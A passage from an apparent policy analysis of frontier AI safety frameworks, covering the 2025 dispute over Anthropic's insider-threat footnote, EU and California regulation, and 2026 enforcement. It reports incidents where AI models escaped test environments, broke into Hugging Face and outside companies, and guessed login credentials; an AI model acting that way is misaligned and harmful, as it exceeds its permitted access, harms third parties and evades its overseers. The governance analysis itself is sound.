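| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | No thresholds for persuasion, cyber operations, or nuclear and radiological weapons; no promise to reach SL4 alone |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Persuasion; harms below its "severe" bar; no thresholds for nuclear and radiological risks; misuse safeguards before release, for models below Critical |
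| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | No tiers for harmful manipulation; most internal use |
| Google DeepMind, framework update (September 2025) | Manipulation below severe scale or outside the high-stakes situations it identifies |
| Meta, framework as of the end of 2025 | Harmful manipulation; misalignment |

The difference over cyber operations is the most surprising. OpenAI had a threshold that Astra could cross, and crossing it brought stricter requirements. Anthropic had listed cyber operations for study in 2025, but Williams and Freund found that version 3.0 no longer mentioned them and gave no explanation. They suggested that Anthropic might now consider such attacks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If so, Anthropic could publish its judgement about the severity of the harm, and outsiders could then dispute it.

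## The dispute over who counts as an insider at Anthropic, 2025

In 2025 Anthropic and its critics disagreed about a footnote in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The footnote excluded some insiders, roughly people with authorised access to an organisation's systems, from the attackers that Anthropic's protections against theft had to stop. Critics first asked how many Anthropic employees the exclusion covered, and later whether it also covered people at other companies. Valve had a similar dispute with its critics in 2019 over the meaning of a few words in an exclusion, and ended it by rewriting them.

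### The footnote of 14 May

Version 2.1 of the policy took effect on 31 March 2025. In it, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", which presumably meant skilled people working for a foreign government. Six weeks later, in version 2.2, Anthropic promised controls against "basic insider risk" and excluded both "sophisticated" and "state-compromised" insiders.

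The new footnote defined the first two kinds of risk by access. A basic insider has no persistent or time-limited access to "systems that process model weights". A sophisticated insider has persistent access to such systems or can request time-limited access. Skill doesn't matter under these definitions, so a skilled hacker in the sales department with no such access would be a basic insider.

Suppose that engineer copies the weights and sells them to a criminal gang. Anthropic's promise apparently covered this theft under the March text, because no government was involved, but not under the May text. The May text widened the exclusion from insiders spying for a government, who are rare, to everyone whose job gave them a way to reach the weights.

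Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. The weapons threat it had in mind involved large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause than theft. The "relatively small number of employees" who might be able to steal a model did not change the risk much. The ASL-3 Security Standard also applied to models that could do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. For those models, the company was mainly worried about sabotage by the AI, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

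The argument about weapons is plausible, but it compares how likely two events are, with little attention to how bad each would be. A single thief who published the weights would permanently give many people a model without safeguards, whereas Anthropic can respond to a jailbreak.

On its policy page, Anthropic called the change a "minor revision".

### Greenblatt's objection

On 22 May, eight days after the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and announced that it had activated the ASL-3 protections. The next day, Greenblatt (2025) objected in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* to "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" so that a company can meet its own requirements. The complaint about timing was more serious than the one about secrecy, since "quietly" is only partly fair: Anthropic had published the new text with its reasons and a marked-up comparison.

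Under the policy, Anthropic had to apply ASL-3 security as soon as it could no longer rule out that a model needed it. Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suspected that the protections Anthropic had ready met the new standard but not the old one. If so, the company might have breached its policy before 14 May. He also listed innocent explanations. For example, Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too costly to keep, or it might have decided about Opus 4 only after the change. Nobody outside the company could tell which explanation was true.

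Greenblatt also asked how many employees the exclusion covered. Anthropic had not explained what counted as a system that processes model weights. He guessed that it included any system through which an employee could work on the weights, other than a tightly restricted interface. The exclusion could then cover a large share of the technical staff. He added that criminals commonly break into a company by taking over an employee's account, and he doubted that defences not required to withstand Anthropic's own engineers would stop a gang using an engineer's login.

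Anthropic's report *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes a defence against this. An employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. A gang with one stolen login would still have to get past the second person. Anthropic also promised in the report to keep improving its "mitigations against more sophisticated insider threats". The company was therefore doing something about these insiders, but the exclusion meant that it could fail to stop one of them without breaking its policy.

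Greenblatt conceded that the lower standard was defensible for the weapons threshold, but he thought it too weak for models that speed up AI research, which less careful developers would want to steal. He did not think a period of weaker security for Opus 4 mattered much, and he considered most other companies' policies worse. His main complaint was that outsiders had to take Anthropic's word that it had complied.

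### Habryka's argument about the cloud companies

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs a web forum where many AI safety researchers debate, argued that Anthropic was probably violating even the relaxed policy. He had sent the company an earlier version of his argument one or two months before. He published it on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft's data centres would host Claude, as Amazon's and Google's already did.

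His argument had four steps:

1. Anthropic's policy lists "corporate espionage teams" among the attackers in scope, and it makes no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
2. Copies of Claude's weights sit in ordinary data centres belonging to these companies. Habryka inferred this from the many regions in which their customers can use Claude.
3. A senior executive at one of the companies could give an espionage team almost unlimited physical access to the machines, for instance by having someone alter the access logs or redirect a new copy of Claude to a different machine.
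4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights. A machine that runs a model has to hold the weights in its memory, and it is very hard to stop someone who controls the hardware from reading them.

For the last step, Habryka pointed to an Anthropic paper on the measures data centres would need to keep a model confidential even from their operators. Most of these measures were not yet standard practice, and he read the paper as a sign that Anthropic's suppliers had not fully implemented them.

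Habryka did not think such a theft was likely. He put the chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it at about 50%, and the chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%. Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur, thought even 6% was far too high, because the theft would be a serious crime and the damage to Microsoft, if it were caught, would far exceed any gain. Habryka answered that Volkswagen had cheated on emissions tests despite similar risks. He also pointed out that Anthropic had promised protection against certain classes of attacker, whether or not they were motivated to attack. He read the policy correctly, although a breach of it is less alarming if the chance of an attempt is only 6% than if an attempt is likely.

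Habryka said he was not even sure that strong security at Anthropic was good for the world. He wanted to know whether the policy constrained the company. If it didn't, he thought people should know that and put their effort into other ways of governing AI.

### Two replies from Anthropic

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections without exception in every environment where it ran its models, including the cloud. He could not discuss particular partners. Habryka asked whether this meant that no cloud company could extract the weights even if its executives wanted to. By Habryka's account, Clinton replied briefly in private that the May change, which had excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

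Holden Karnofsky, who later led the 2026 rewrite of the policy, also wrote publicly that the theft Habryka described was out of scope and that the May change had made this clear. He doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft given the level of AI at the time.

This reply works only if an executive at Amazon or Google can be an "insider" at Anthropic. Habryka had assumed the word meant Anthropic's employees, or at most its contractors. He argued that otherwise Anthropic could send its weights to the head of any competing company and then classify that person as a sophisticated insider.

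Karnofsky looked up the term and found a page from the US agency CISA that he thought supported him. CISA defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, even if they don't work there. He thought this was a natural category for security purposes, because people with authorised access are hard to defend against wherever they work, and a company has its own reasons to keep their number small and to vet them. He was mainly concerned about terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and didn't think theft by a cloud company would add much to that risk.

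Habryka said he asked between five and 15 people, many with some background in security, and none had read the word Karnofsky's way. Responses from Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini also matched his reading. This is weak evidence, since he chose the people and wrote the questions, but it shows that the reading Anthropic relied on was not obvious to people who knew the field.

He also estimated that, on Karnofsky's definition, the exclusion covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and the others he had asked had assumed 50 to 100. Karnofsky rejected the larger figure, though neither of them gave a count. Karnofsky did not believe that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights, and he expected insiders at Anthropic to outnumber those elsewhere.

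### What "authorised access" changed

By now the dispute involved two different tests of who counted as an insider. The footnote refers to access to "systems that process model weights", while Karnofsky was talking about authorised access to the weights themselves. A technician who services machines in a data centre might well have the first kind of access but not the second.

When Habryka pointed this out, Karnofsky confirmed that he had meant people with authorised access to the weights. He wrote that he had asked colleagues but still didn't know why the footnote was worded differently. He later added that, in his view, the scope included employees of partner companies who could physically reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights.

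This undid much of his first reply. If the people who could carry out the theft are in scope, Anthropic can't answer Habryka by pointing to the exclusion and has to show that its protections would stop them. Karnofsky's impression was that they would, and that Anthropic was broadly following both the letter and the spirit of its policy. But he added that the judgement was not his to make and that he did not know all the details of how the company had vetted its partners.

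Habryka thought the protections would probably fail. He also wondered which executives at the cloud companies had authorised access and so remained excluded. He guessed that hundreds of people outside Anthropic, or perhaps only tens, had both the opportunity and a motive to get at the weights. Karnofsky noted that Anthropic would still treat a theft by an excluded person as a security incident. The exchange ended after he said he had nothing more to add.

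### Could the hardware stop an executive?

Another participant disputed Habryka's claim that executives could more or less walk up to the machines and take what they wanted. Entering a server room is different from reading a customer's data. Amazon designed its Nitro system, the hardware and software underneath its cloud servers, so that no employee can read customers' data, however senior they are. There is no master account, even for maintenance. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the system and found no gaps that would undermine these claims.

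This is good evidence against the simplest version of the attack, in which an administrator logs in and copies a file. It is weaker evidence against an attack by a team that opens the machine and attacks the chips, which was Habryka's concern. He argued that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success, and that a moderately skilled team could get the weights out of a typical rack running Claude. The evidence about Nitro also covered only Amazon. The participant offered it as an example of what any competent cloud company does, but Google and Microsoft would need their own reviews.

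Another critic objected that Habryka had not analysed Anthropic's actual arrangements. Cloud customers often have to trust their suppliers to some extent, and they compensate with contracts, monitoring and other controls. The critic argued that Habryka had no case unless he showed that those controls were inadequate. Habryka did base his conclusion on how data centres usually work. But he could hardly have examined controls that Anthropic kept confidential, and he accepted that publishing them might help attackers.

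Anthropic's earlier publications partly support Clinton's claim. In its May 2025 report, Anthropic requires partners that run its models to have security controls equivalent to its own, including "insider threat protections", audit logs and a procedure for approving access. It also lists attacks on cloud providers as one way a thief might reach the weights. These measures mostly address a dishonest employee or an outside hacker. The published description doesn't cover the harder case of an executive who can order colleagues to approve the access and edit the logs.

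### Words and facts

Some of these disagreements are about what the policy meant, and others are about what happens in data centres. The table shows how much of each a reader could settle using only version 2.2 of the policy.

| Question | Answer from the text alone | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Were corporate espionage teams in scope? | Yes, by name | None |
| Did "insider" include people at cloud companies? | Probably not | What the drafters intended, if the text is ambiguous |
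| Were the cloud companies among the "~10" excluded non-state groups? | Possibly | Anthropic's own list, if it had one |
| Who at the cloud companies had authorised access to the weights? | No answer | Contracts and access records |
| Could a team with physical access copy the weights? | No answer | Tests on the machines actually in use |

Habryka's reading of "insider" fits the text better. Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees" in its list of attackers, and justified the change by the small number of "employees" who might be able to steal a model. A separate clause required Anthropic to document how its protections would hold in a partner's environment. That clause would have covered much less if everyone at the partner who could reach the weights were excluded. The strongest counterargument is that the policy never defined "insider", and security specialists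 also use the word for people who are not employees.

The exclusion for about ten non-state groups with a state's resources seems to help Anthropic more than Habryka allowed. He argued that the theft he described would not require the unknown software flaws the clause mentions, and that the number would soon exceed ten if it included companies like Amazon and Google. But the policy excluded these groups for their capabilities, regardless of the method they use. Google has the money, and its Project Zero team has the skills. A lawyer for Anthropic could make a reasonable case from this clause, though Karnofsky relied on the footnote instead.

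Anthropic's promise to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" also gave it a weak defence, that three unusually well-placed companies might fall outside "most". The defence is weak because the policy goes on to name the groups it covers. But the policy doesn't say how to measure "highly protected", so even complete information about the data centres might not settle whether Anthropic had kept its promise.

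The two men were closer on the substance than their exchange suggests. Karnofsky thought that protection against theft by a cloud company was unnecessary at this level of AI. Habryka thought it reasonable for Anthropic not to promise protection against its largest American competitors, as long as it said so in the policy.

### No neutral reader

Habryka offered to bet on how a third party acceptable to both sides would read the policy, and put his chance of winning at 75%, but nobody appointed a third party. Karnofsky was not persuaded that his own reading was the unusual one, though he was not confident about it either.

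Anthropic's policy didn't provide for an outside arbiter. Where the text was unintentionally ambiguous, the company would follow the judgement of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, and would aim to clarify the text in the next update. Only staff had a formal channel for reporting a possible breach. An outside firm would review compliance about once a year, but its review covered only the main procedures, so it had no mandate to decide whether the model weights were safe in somebody else's data centre.

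Kravets could at least demonstrate his attack on Steam on his own computer. Habryka could not lawfully test his claim.

### What became of the clause

Karnofsky told Habryka that he would push to clarify or revise the wording in the next version of the policy. He also said the dispute had added to his doubts about putting so much detail into the policy, because it was hard to know in advance which measures would matter.

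The next version, the rewrite of February 2026, dropped both the list of attackers and the footnote, and Anthropic did not say in it who had counted as an insider. In version 3.4, Anthropic describes the security side of its ASL-3 protections only as "a number of noteworthy security controls" and no longer names the attackers those controls should stop. Its recommendation to the industry for models that could help with known chemical or biological weapons asks for precautions against "opportunistic theft". Theft by an espionage team acting on an executive's orders would not be opportunistic, so the recommendation is close to what Karnofsky had thought necessary.

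In its non-binding recommendations for models that can automate research, Anthropic now mentions "malicious employees and other insiders". The phrase implies that some insiders are not employees, as Karnofsky had maintained, but here Anthropic includes them among the people a developer should guard against.

Anthropic has also begun to publish more about its defences. In the first Risk Report under the new policy, it undertook to discuss its security controls as well as its models' capabilities. The Responsible Scaling Officer still makes the judgement calls on what the policy means, but the policy no longer states an aim to clarify ambiguous wording in the next update.

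## Laws that limit the developer's choice, 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, when Habryka and Karnofsky were arguing about who counted as an insider, no regulator could settle the question. That began to change in 2026. California's law on AI safety frameworks took effect in January, and in August the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules for advanced models. Both set a minimum list of subjects that a developer must address, as protection profiles once did in much more detail for operating systems. The new laws mostly leave the developer to decide how much protection is enough.

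### The European code and its "security goal"

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks to society at large. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the details. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act and a minimum standard of practice. Euronews (2026) reported that most leading Western developers signed it but Meta did not. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

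The code's safety and security chapter limits which harms a signatory can exclude. Every signatory has to assess the risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. This requirement is probably why OpenAI, which had dropped manipulation from its Preparedness Framework, included it again in its Frontier Governance Framework.

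The chapter also limits which attackers a signatory can exclude. Each signatory must define a "security goal" that specifies which attackers its protections are meant to stop. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects given what its models can do. According to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, the necessary protections depend on this goal, but they include securing unreleased model weights and guarding against insider threats.

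A signatory therefore can't exclude all insiders, but it might still exclude some. Anthropic's May 2025 footnote kept "basic" insiders in scope and excluded the more dangerous ones, and a company could argue that a goal with that scope includes insider threats. A requirement to include insiders would not by itself have settled the argument with Habryka, which was about who counted as an insider.

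The code does not name states, but a company that expects a foreign intelligence service to try to steal its model has to include that service in its goal. Few leading developers could plausibly say they don't expect this.

The developer also keeps much of the control over how well its defences must work. It must reduce any risk it finds unacceptable to an acceptable level before going further, but it proposes the test of what is acceptable and must justify that test.

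The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, is the body that can challenge this justification. Under the AI Act, companies that build products on somebody else's model may file a complaint with the office, and a Scientific Panel of independent experts may send it a formal alert about a dangerous model. A researcher who has only read a company's policy and thinks it too narrow can do neither, and would have to persuade one of these bodies to take up the matter.

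### What the Commission can do since August 2026

The duties on developers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrective measures or impose fines until 2 August 2026, according to Tech Policy Press. It can now fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, which would be $600 million for a company with sales of $20 billion. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the AI Office can also ask a developer to restrict a model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

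Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the office had the legal powers but needed more political backing, money and expertise. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin thought the powers themselves were limited, because a company told to withdraw a model can answer that it has already shut that model down and is using another. Pandit thought it was better to ask which powers could prevent the next incident, and suggested that regulators might restrict a model's internet access until its developer had fixed the safety problems.

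The Commission began with requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) adds that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The security questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

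### The agents that left their tests

Incidents during AI testing gave the Commission reason to ask. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had got into three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. The model had found information online and guessed login details that it treated as within the scope of the test.

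Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and formally requested more information about the breaches, including whether they had affected organisations based in the EU.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the office was assessing the two companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Opening proceedings would not be a finding that either company broke the law.

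The office may also be unaware of some incidents. Soares says OpenAI failed to file a report that the Act required about an incident in May, when its models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of code. The Scientific Panel has warned Virkkunen that many other incidents may go unreported.

### Does the research exemption cover an escape?

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. Both the OpenAI and the Anthropic incidents happened during tests, so the companies could argue that the Act does not cover the incidents. Lawmakers rather than developers wrote this exclusion, but the dispute over it resembles the earlier ones.

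Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, considers the exemption clear. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, Scannell argued that the drafters never imagined agents escaping during tests. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escaped on its own.

An unnamed Commission official gave the opposite reading. The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act "in the testing phase", but the Act became enforceable once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The official thought this had happened with Hugging Face, which operates globally, and the incident also affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

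In September the Commission had told Soares, more broadly, that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies throughout a model's life, starting with its main training run. The two statements are compatible if the duty exists during testing but the Commission chooses not to enforce it until something goes wrong. A developer would still expect quite different things from each statement, as some invented cases show.

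| Case | Scannell's reading | The official's reading | The Commission's statement of September |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model escapes and damages a company in Lyon | Outside the Act | Inside | Inside |
| An unreleased model escapes and damages only a company in Ohio | Outside | Probably outside | Inside |
| An unreleased model tries to escape and fails | Outside | Outside | Inside |
| A model already on sale in the EU escapes during a further test | Probably inside | Inside | Inside |

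Scannell has the stronger argument about the Act's wording. The Act is "product legislation", as Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares, and it depends on events such as placing a product on the market. Breaking into a server does not place a model on the market. But Gori saw no clear consensus on how the office's powers apply to models still in testing.

The Commission's best textual argument is probably the exception for real-world tests, because an agent loose in Hugging Face's systems was in the real world. But OpenAI had not planned a test there, and the exception seems to have been written for companies that deliberately try out a system on real users.

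Scannell's reading would subject a company to the Act if it carefully planned a real-world test, but exempt a company that let an agent reach the same systems by accident. This odd result counts against his reading as policy, even if he is right about the law. The official's reading avoids this problem but makes fines depend on luck. If two developers ran the same careless test, only the one whose agent happened to reach a European customer would face a fine. If the aim is to prevent escapes, the carelessness matters more than where the agent ends up.

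Gori pointed to a similar problem in EU product liability rules, under which a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. Gori asked whether an AI developer should only have to say that it did not want an escape, or whether regulators should look at what it did to prevent one. Looking at what the developer did would be a fairer test and would work equally well for escape attempts that fail.

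Some of these models may also never go on sale. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, quotes OpenAI's technical report on the breach, in which an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. If the Act applied only to models that a company eventually releases, OpenAI could keep the most dangerous one outside it by never releasing it. Andrš argues that companies cannot assume the Act is limited in this way. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* had warned researchers in 2025 not to rely too much on the Act's exceptions.

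A court may eventually have to decide whether a developer's tests are exempt and whether the code's list of risks and attackers protects outsiders from a model that is still in the laboratory.

### California: the developer must keep its own promises

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with yearly revenues above $500 million. The computing threshold could go out of date as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so a state department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, beginning by January 2027.

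A framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, several of which cover threats that developers had chosen to exclude. The company must explain how it secures unreleased model weights against "internal or external parties", so it has to address insiders. It must also cover risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. But the law sets no minimum strength for any of these protections. A developer could write that it makes no attempt to stop theft by its senior engineers and would probably still meet the requirement to describe its approach.

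SB 53 sets a minimum size for the harm by defining a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. This threshold is far lower than the one for "severe harm" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

The law also limits how the harm comes about, which reduces the effect of the lower bar. The model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or commit a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight. Manipulation is not on the list. If a model stole $10 billion from a bank by itself, the theft would count, but it apparently would not if a criminal gang directed the model at every step.

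Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Most kinds of reportable incident involve a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and nobody seems to have reported an injury from the Hugging Face breach. A breach like that would probably count only if the model, outside a test designed to provoke deception, had deceived its developer to get around controls and so materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. According to a California State Assembly committee's analysis, late amendments narrowed certain kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm.

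The law also prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply with their frameworks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million before the late amendments.

A company may still change its framework at any time. If the change is material, the company must publish it with a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's late change to its insider clause in 2025 would have been lawful under this rule, since the company published its reasons.

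New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came about a month after it took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, according to the accompanying safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached this level but could not rule it out.

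The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking its Preparedness Framework and therefore the law. The group argued that at the High level the framework required safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI had added safeguards against misuse by customers, but it did not appear to have added the ones against the model's own misbehavior, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

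OpenAI had already answered in a note in the system card. It said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could be read as requiring such safeguards for any internal use of a model with High cyber capability. It had meant to require them only when this capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI did not believe that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability, and promised to clarify the wording.

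The condition has a sensible basis, since a model that can hack but can't carry out a long plan is less likely to succeed in escaping or sabotaging research. But OpenAI admitted that it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a public test of how well models complete tasks on a computer, and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this ability, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped global rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

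The system card also makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that it had met the stricter reading anyway. The company had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months, but only after the use had occurred. It conceded that this monitoring did not prevent harm in the way that an adequate report on safeguards for internal use would require.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, had read the documents and did not find the wording ambiguous. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed, and only requires the company not to violate the plan or lie about it.

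Valve had also explained in 2019 what it meant by an exclusion, but its explanation narrowed the exclusion and brought a rejected report into scope. OpenAI's explanation widened the exclusion, and the company published it with the model it affected. A developer that discovers its published promise is stricter than it intended can revise the promise before releasing the model. OpenAI may have had the intention it described, but nobody outside the company could have relied on that intention.

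OpenAI said it was confident it complied with SB 53. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation.

If the Attorney General sued, good faith might not be a complete defence. The exception for honest and reasonable statements applies to the ban on misleading statements, but not to the separate violation of failing to comply with one's own framework. A court would therefore have to decide what the framework meant. Habryka had nobody to decide this for him in 2025. A court could now do so in principle for the Midas Project, although the group can't bring the case itself.

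When OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May, it described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. If only the newer document counts as OpenAI's framework under SB 53, the company could break a promise in the Preparedness Framework without violating its legal duty to follow its own framework. That duty also gives developers a reason to put fewer promises in the document that binds them.

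### Pressure without a specific AI law

The breach of Hugging Face also led American officials to use more general powers. Fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, asked OpenAI to stop all tests like those that led to the hacking until it showed it could run them in a controlled and responsible way (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). This would put the burden of proof on the developer, but it was a request in a letter. Bot Mutiny also lists a legal nonprofit's lawsuit under California's computer crime law, which OpenAI calls completely without merit, and demands by the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, for documents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

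General laws such as these have an advantage over the AI Act here, because a ban on breaking into computers applies whether or not the AI model that broke in was on the market. But they apply only after the damage is done, and a framework is supposed to prevent it. OpenAI did take some preventive steps of its own in August, including pausing its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

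### Two proposals for a federal law

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026), the bill would not require model evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

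The government would bear the burden of proof, and a judge would decide. This would protect developers from officials who block a model on a hunch. It would also make it very hard for the government to act on a threat the developer has excluded from its testing, because the best evidence would come from tests that nobody had run. Even with good evidence, the government might struggle to show that a catastrophe was imminent if it did not yet have access to the model.

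Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, and SB 53 gives way to federal law wherever the two conflict. Depending on its wording, the draft could remove the duty on which the Midas Project based its complaint. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Dario Amodei's proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) would give the government more power over developers. Developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Developers would no longer be the only ones deciding which threats to look for, and the rules would cover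 models during training, a stage companies have often left out of their frameworks. The government's power to stop a training run would depend largely on how strong a case it had to make.

Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic can pay for resident evaluators and wait three months more easily than a new competitor can. A revenue threshold like California's would partly address this concern by sparing small companies the heaviest duties, but it would do less for a competitor that had just passed the threshold and was still trying to catch up.

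## Who could settle a dispute: seven candidates compared

Regulators in Europe and California can now question some of the exclusions AI developers write. But no one is required to hear a complaint from an outsider who thinks a company has misread or abused an exclusion in its safety framework. At least seven kinds of adjudicator could hear such complaints. Some already have part of the authority, while others exist mainly as proposals.

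### What an adjudicator needs

Six qualities matter most:

- **Independence:** the adjudicator loses nothing by ruling against the developer.
- **Access:** it can see confidential evidence, such as contracts, access records and test results.
- **Technical skill:** it can judge whether an excluded attack would work.
- **Speed:** it can rule while the answer still affects a decision about a model.
- **Power to bind:** the developer has to act on the ruling.
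- **A right of appeal:** outsiders can bring a case and challenge the result.

No candidate has all six, partly because the six conflict. The developer holds most of the evidence about its own systems, so the people with the best access are usually those it employs or has chosen. A body that can impose heavy penalties must also give the developer a proper chance to defend itself, which takes time.

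### The developer's own officer

Anthropic already leaves the interpretation of its Responsible Scaling Policy to its Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer also reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy.

The officer can ask the drafters what they meant, read the contract with a cloud company and find out who can reach the model weights, perhaps in a single afternoon. Nobody outside the company has as much access. The company is also likely to act on the officer's answer, because the officer oversees how it carries out the policy.

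The main objection is that one person has too many roles. The officer proposes changes to the policy, approves decisions to develop or release models, interprets the rules for those decisions, and receives reports that the company has broken them. Suppose the officer has approved a release and someone points out that a strict reading of one clause would forbid it. The officer must either adopt the looser reading or admit a mistake that the chief executive also made. An honest person might well choose correctly, but outsiders could not check, since the policy does not require the officer to publish interpretations.

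Anthropic gives its staff some protection. They can report a possible breach anonymously, and at least one possible recipient is an executive who does not answer to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, the possible recipients must include a board member. Outsiders have no such channel. An easy improvement would be for the officer to publish each interpretation with reasons, so that people could hold the company to it later.

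### A board or trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body meant to help the company pursue its public benefit mission, and it appoints some of the company's directors. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined the Trust. At least one trustee therefore has long experience of deciding what disputed texts mean.

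The Trust gained its most relevant power on 29 April 2026, when Anthropic authorised it to request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report. Anthropic also needs the Trust's approval when choosing the reviewers. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely because its models add little to the risk that other developers already create, both the board and the Trust must approve the report, which gives the Trust something close to a veto in that situation.

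The Trust had not requested a review by the time of the August Risk Report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) wrote that he would at minimum request one next time. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed a safeguard failure that was a good reason to do so. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Outside contractors use these platforms to converse with models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging.

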